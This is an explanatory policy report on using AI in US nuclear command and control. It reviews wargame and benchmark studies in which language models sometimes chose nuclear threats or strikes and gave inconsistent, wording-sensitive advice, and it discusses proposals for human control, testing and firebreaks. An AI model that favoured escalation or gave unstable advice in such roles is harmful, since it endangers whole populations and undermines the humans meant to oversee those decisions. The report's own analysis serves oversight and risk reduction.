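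Several things limit what this result shows. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story. The game also ended at the deadline, so it did not cover the aftermath. He counts every option above a certain point on the scale as tactical use, including threats of a strategic strike, so the percentages may include games in which a model only made a threat. The models played leaders with assigned personalities instead of advising a leader. Newer models have replaced all three.

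Press coverage made the results sound worse than they were. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the claim that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne's 95 percent figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, a category that begins with alerts and posturing.

Jensen and his colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got results that look far milder. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose from five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, and the combined rate for threats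 and use ranged from 8 percent for the most restrained model to 23 percent for the least restrained.

Much of the gap between the two studies may arise because the benchmark counts single decisions and Payne counts whole games. A small chance of escalation on each decision can add up to a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an 8 percent chance of choosing a nuclear threat or strike on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about 74 percent of games. At 2 percent per turn, the benchmark's limit for nuclear use, the figure would be 28 percent. Turns in a real crisis are not independent, because each side reacts to the other, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

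Jensen and colleagues also found that the models answered inconsistently, which matters more in an adviser than average aggressiveness. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know that the same system might have given the opposite advice a minute later. Staff could ask many times and report the spread of answers to show the uncertainty, but consistent answers can also be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

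The benchmark is also relevant to Wolfsthal's other objections. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised one model's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points, so wording can influence the AI adviser as well as the president. In a small follow-up with 136 answers, a quarter of those written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. China's public statements can't settle questions like whether it would keep to that policy in a war.

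This study had no human comparison group, and its multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information or consulting allies. A government would need to know whether a person decides better or worse with an AI adviser than without one, and neither experiment measured that.

### How it looks to the other side

Even a good American AI adviser could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis if rivals misjudged it. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that states would assume the worst about each other's automation, for instance that an adversary had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believes this will expect no human on the other side to catch a false alarm, and will feel pressure to act early. Aguirre adds that AI exercises and routine software updates could look like preparations for war. Promises of human control are hard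 to verify because no state wants to open its command software to inspection.

Equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces makes an attack easier to misread. Hays notes that the military's AEHF satellites, which can carry nuclear orders, have mostly carried conventional communications. An enemy that jams them to win a conventional battle also interferes with a channel to the nuclear forces, and Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. AI tools may also become shared if commanders begin to use conventional targeting software in nuclear planning. Hirsh reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate decisions about conventional and nuclear weapons.

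AI can also affect decision time from outside the command system. Wolfsthal gives the example of Chinese underwater drones hunting American submarines. If the drones worked, the United States would lose confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a president could no longer count on being able to wait out an attack before responding. He would again have only the 15 or 30 minutes of a missile's flight to decide, however good his advisers were.

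Russia and China have the same fear about the United States. Wolfsthal describes a "splendid strike", in which American conventional weapons destroy much of a rival's nuclear force and missile defenses stop most of what is left. Mobile missiles have been the main obstacle, since the attacker has to find them all at once. AI-driven targeting and planning could make such a strike look more feasible. If the attacker destroyed 90 of a rival's 100 mobile missiles and defenses stopped half of the rest, five would still get through, and the prospect of that catastrophe would deter almost any president. But the rival's leaders cannot be sure that even five would get through, and Wolfsthal notes that an imperfect strike could still leave them open to nuclear blackmail.

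They could respond by dispersing their missiles earlier in a crisis, or by preparing to launch them on warning, before they could be destroyed. They might also automate launch decisions. Long notes that AI-only decision-making would appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch if Soviet leaders were dead. American targeting software could therefore push a rival toward the kind of automation that the United States says it opposes.

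AI can also help a country hide its missiles. Workshop participants thought China might use it to predict and track American surveillance and move its missiles out of view. Nobody outside the two governments can say which side would gain more, and a leader who doesn't know may plan for the worse possibility.

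## What do Wolfsthal and FAS recommend for US policy and for talks with other nuclear states?

In September 2025 Wolfsthal told Politico that, as far as FAS could tell, the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" on whether and how AI should go into NC3. A senior official told Politico that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons, according to Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. The official's statement addressed who decides on a launch, but not Wolfsthal's question of who decides which software may warn or advise that person, and by what test.

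Based on public evidence, the gap was still mostly open in autumn 2026. Classified rules may exist, which is presumably why Wolfsthal hedged.

### What US law and policy cover

Congress came closest to a rule in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The section states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and names three concerns: how weapons systems function, how the forces check that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. But it is a statement of policy with no test attached, so an engineer adding machine learning to a missile-warning system could not learn from it how reliable the software had to be. Wolfsthal's flashing red box, which turns a fueling report into a claim about intent, would not clearly violate the section on any of the three points.

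General Cotton's 2025 promise to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president is broader, but it includes no method for checking a particular tool. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

The fiscal 2026 act, signed in December 2025, has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). DefenseScoop (2025) described a new steering committee in the legislation that would develop a strategy for adopting AI across the military, including whether people could override it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* mentions no rule on AI in NC3, though it covers only selected nuclear provisions. The same act does set detailed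 requirements for the B-21 bomber, making the Air Force report on its progress and costs in six-month steps.

The Pentagon was moving toward faster AI adoption. Its January 2026 strategy is "AI-First" and treats adoption as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act with a stricter rule, which would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons and military AI more generally, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and shut down a system, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Draft text from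 Gillibrand's office (2026) lists NC3 and time-sensitive decision support among "high-consequence" uses of AI, which is closer to Wolfsthal's idea of sorting by use than anything in the committee's draft.

According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the House bill has one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the Senate language becomes law, it will settle the point on which almost everyone already agrees, but early warning and advice to the president will still have no rules of their own.

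### Turning a principle into a requirement

The 2025 workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists makes five unsigned recommendations. Wolfsthal ran the program that published them, and in their paper he and Stephenson also call for clear metrics of risk and benefit. They recommend studying how the AI already used in military warning and intelligence work has performed, a step that is not among the report's five.

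FAS first wants the organizations that run NC3 to write guidelines and metrics for judging each proposed use of AI. It then wants them to turn meaningful human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard that requires people to understand a decision and be able to change it, not only approve it. Workshop participants thought experts should define the term for Congress. They also suggested building broader political support by talking less about ethics and more about how AI fails.

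Requirements are useful because inspectors can test them. FAS proposes no wording, but one requirement for a warning display might be that an officer can open the raw radar and satellite data within five seconds, with the AI switched off. Another might be a visible mark on any words that a model wrote. Neither would make an officer look at the raw data, so FAS also recommends training people to think critically about AI under stress and to keep up the skills they would need without it.

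Much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI. FAS saw this as an opportunity, because the military has to redesign the equipment first and can write limits into the new designs. For example, satellite and radar data might reach a command center on separate lines. If the contract keeps them separate all the way to the officer's screen, engineers can later add an AI tool beside them. If designers merge the lines early to save money, separating them again means rebuilding part of a system that the military can never switch off.

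The difficulty, Hays points out, is that although STRATCOM's commander leads the NC3 enterprise, several other organizations hold too many of the responsibilities. A limit that no single office owns could therefore be left out as work moves from one contract to another. Hays also thinks the systems now being built may still be operating when AI far exceeds human abilities. Limits based on what today's models can't do would then be outdated.

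### Other ways to gain decision time

The remaining domestic recommendation is to compare AI with the alternatives before buying it. The Federation of American Scientists lists changes of doctrine, reorganization and simpler upgrades as alternatives, but doesn't work through a comparison. The table below compares them using the invented timings from the earlier example, in which the steps other than the president's decision take a total of 18 minutes. The simpler upgrade is better communications equipment that saves two minutes on the briefing and two on the order.

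| Change | Decision time with 30 minutes' warning | Decision time with 15 minutes' warning | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 minutes | None (3 minutes too late) | Those of the present system |
| AI halves the time for confirming and briefing | 18 minutes | 3 minutes | An error that nobody has time to find |
| Faster calls and transmission, without AI | 16 minutes | 1 minute | Ordinary faults and hacking |
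| A policy of riding out the attack | Not limited by flight time | Not limited by flight time | Losing missiles, leaders or communications before responding |

In this example, AI gains two minutes more than better equipment does. A buyer would have to decide whether those two minutes justify accepting a kind of error that is harder to notice. A faster briefing might provide most of the same benefit.

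The change of doctrine gains far more time. It also makes a false alarm much less dangerous, because a president who waits will find out that no missiles have landed. But it makes the "always" half of the always/never requirement harder to meet, since a rival might hope to kill the president or cut communications before any order went out. Land-based missiles in fixed silos would also be exposed, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2026 act made it a permanent requirement to keep at least 400 of them deployed. A president could still choose to lose some of these missiles and rely on submarines.

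The comparison might therefore change where AI is used instead of ruling it out. A country that plans to ride out an attack needs communications that survive one, and software that finds working routes for messages could help. But Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk, because it could accidentally leave a key decision-maker out of the conversation and so shift authority to someone else.

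### Who would run the tests?

The most detailed plan for filling the guidance gap is the fellow's memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. It gives five bodies the job of writing a common framework:

- STRATCOM
- the Pentagon's policy office
- the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defense
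- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency
- the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads

STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry out the assessments. The Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defense and energy officials settle requirements and trade-offs, would use the results. DARPA and the AI office would join the council, which currently has no members who specialize in AI.

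The assessments would measure how often a model invents information when it works with realistic data, which may be highly sensitive. They would have operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also attack the system and watch how the software and the people react.

One weakness of the plan is that STRATCOM would help write and run the framework and would command many of the systems being tested, while its leaders are already arguing for AI. Hays asks for independent audits, which would help. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office test military AI, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The other weakness is that the memo sets no pass mark. Even if it did, ordinary testing could hardly show that a system had met it for the rare shared failures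 that matter most in early warning.

The Federation of American Scientists' March 2026 options fit well with the memo. The Federation recommends evaluating the whole human-AI team, since a model can pass every test by itself while the officer who relies on it has stopped checking its output. In his background paper, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment also proposes extending the program that vets people for nuclear duty. He cites reported cases in which people's behavior changed after they interacted with AI systems.

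FAS also wants "firebreaks" to stop support tools from drifting into decision roles. For example, planners might take software that predicts which missiles need repair and begin feeding its forecasts into estimates of how many missiles would work in a war. If those estimates then shaped the options that a president sees, the software's mistakes would matter much more, even though the software itself hadn't changed. Under the FAS proposal, the new use would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorization. The rule would work only if somebody noticed the new use, which is harder when people share the output in spreadsheets.

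Because private companies build most advanced AI, FAS also recommends that they set their own red lines, such as refusing to let their models hold launch authority. It cites Anthropic's early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards as an example of what happens when a company and the government disagree.

All this checking could delay software that would make nuclear forces safer. One reason to worry about delay is that old equipment fails too, as the faulty chip did in 1980. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) provides weaker support for the objection. It finds that writing on the subject is mostly negative, which might mean that experts are overlooking benefits, but its count comes from a search with the Perplexity chatbot and excludes articles by or about the US military, where many of the supporters are. FAS meets part of the objection by putting maintenance, logistics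 and the search for software vulnerabilities first. It offers less to someone who thinks better early warning is urgent.

### Talking to China and Russia

In talks with other nuclear states, the Federation of American Scientists would begin with shared terms and confidence-building measures, which reassure a rival without limiting its weapons, and leave more ambitious agreements for later. Shared terms matter because the United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control without agreeing on what it means. One government could honestly make that promise with a president who weighs the evidence in mind, while another could be thinking of an officer who has thirty seconds to press "confirm".

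In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that Washington affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. China made the commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Russia has made no matching commitment. The agreement also doesn't cover the uses of AI that worry Wolfsthal most, warning and advice, because they come before authorization.

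Four governments share a vague norm on AI in nuclear decisions, so Hays went too far when he wrote in January 2026 that no binding agreements "or even shared norms" governed it. He is right that there are no binding agreements. He wants Washington to lead talks on transparency and on limits, including a ban on fully automated launch. He also raises the possibility of hotlines between AI systems, which would require each side to trust the other's software as well as its own.

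Two academic experts on China gave the 2025 workshop an uncertain picture. The United States and China each assume that the other is pursuing AI in nuclear systems to gain an advantage. The little public information available suggests that China's military is moving toward "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralized command, but Chinese views range from worried to optimistic. Xi may be less enthusiastic than his generals, since a leader who has gathered so much power may not want to trust a machine's judgment. He might also welcome talks on AI to look cooperative without limiting his nuclear buildup. If so, the talks could still reduce the risk of an accident, but US officials shouldn't mistake them for arms control.

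Participants also asked whether anything China does should change American decisions about AI. For some uses it clearly should, such as when Chinese drones threaten American submarines. But an American warning system that mistakes sunlight for missiles is just as dangerous whether or not China has automated its own, so most of the FAS recommendations are worth following even if no rival does the same.

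Verification is harder, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether a person inside a command center is really making the decision. The fellow acknowledges in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that states may have no way to verify human control in each other's systems. Even an inspector who saw the software could not be sure that it would stay the same after the next update. Participants in the federation's 2026 roundtable did not expect to copy the treaty system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors under that system can account for uranium and plutonium, but Panda argues that computing power is a poor equivalent because a model's danger also depends on its data, training and design.

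Some steps would be useful even if they can't be verified. Governments could warn each other before large AI exercises, compare testing methods, or explain which functions they keep separate from AI. A state could lie about any of these, so none would justify a rival relaxing its own precautions. The workshop also favored unofficial talks among experts, and some public discussion of this kind has continued. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), a July 2026 panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems included Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment and Jason Pruet of OpenAI. Kimball also describes the United States, Russia and China as seeking to upgrade their arsenals, which makes official restraint harder.

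In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for fail-safe reviews, in which a nuclear state examines its own weapons, warning and command systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. These reviews avoid much of the verification problem because Russia and China could carry out their own without showing the results to Washington. They could also find AI that arrived in an ordinary software update without anyone proposing it, whereas the framework in the fellow's memo would judge proposed AI tools. Because AI software changes often, each state would also need a rule for when to repeat its review.
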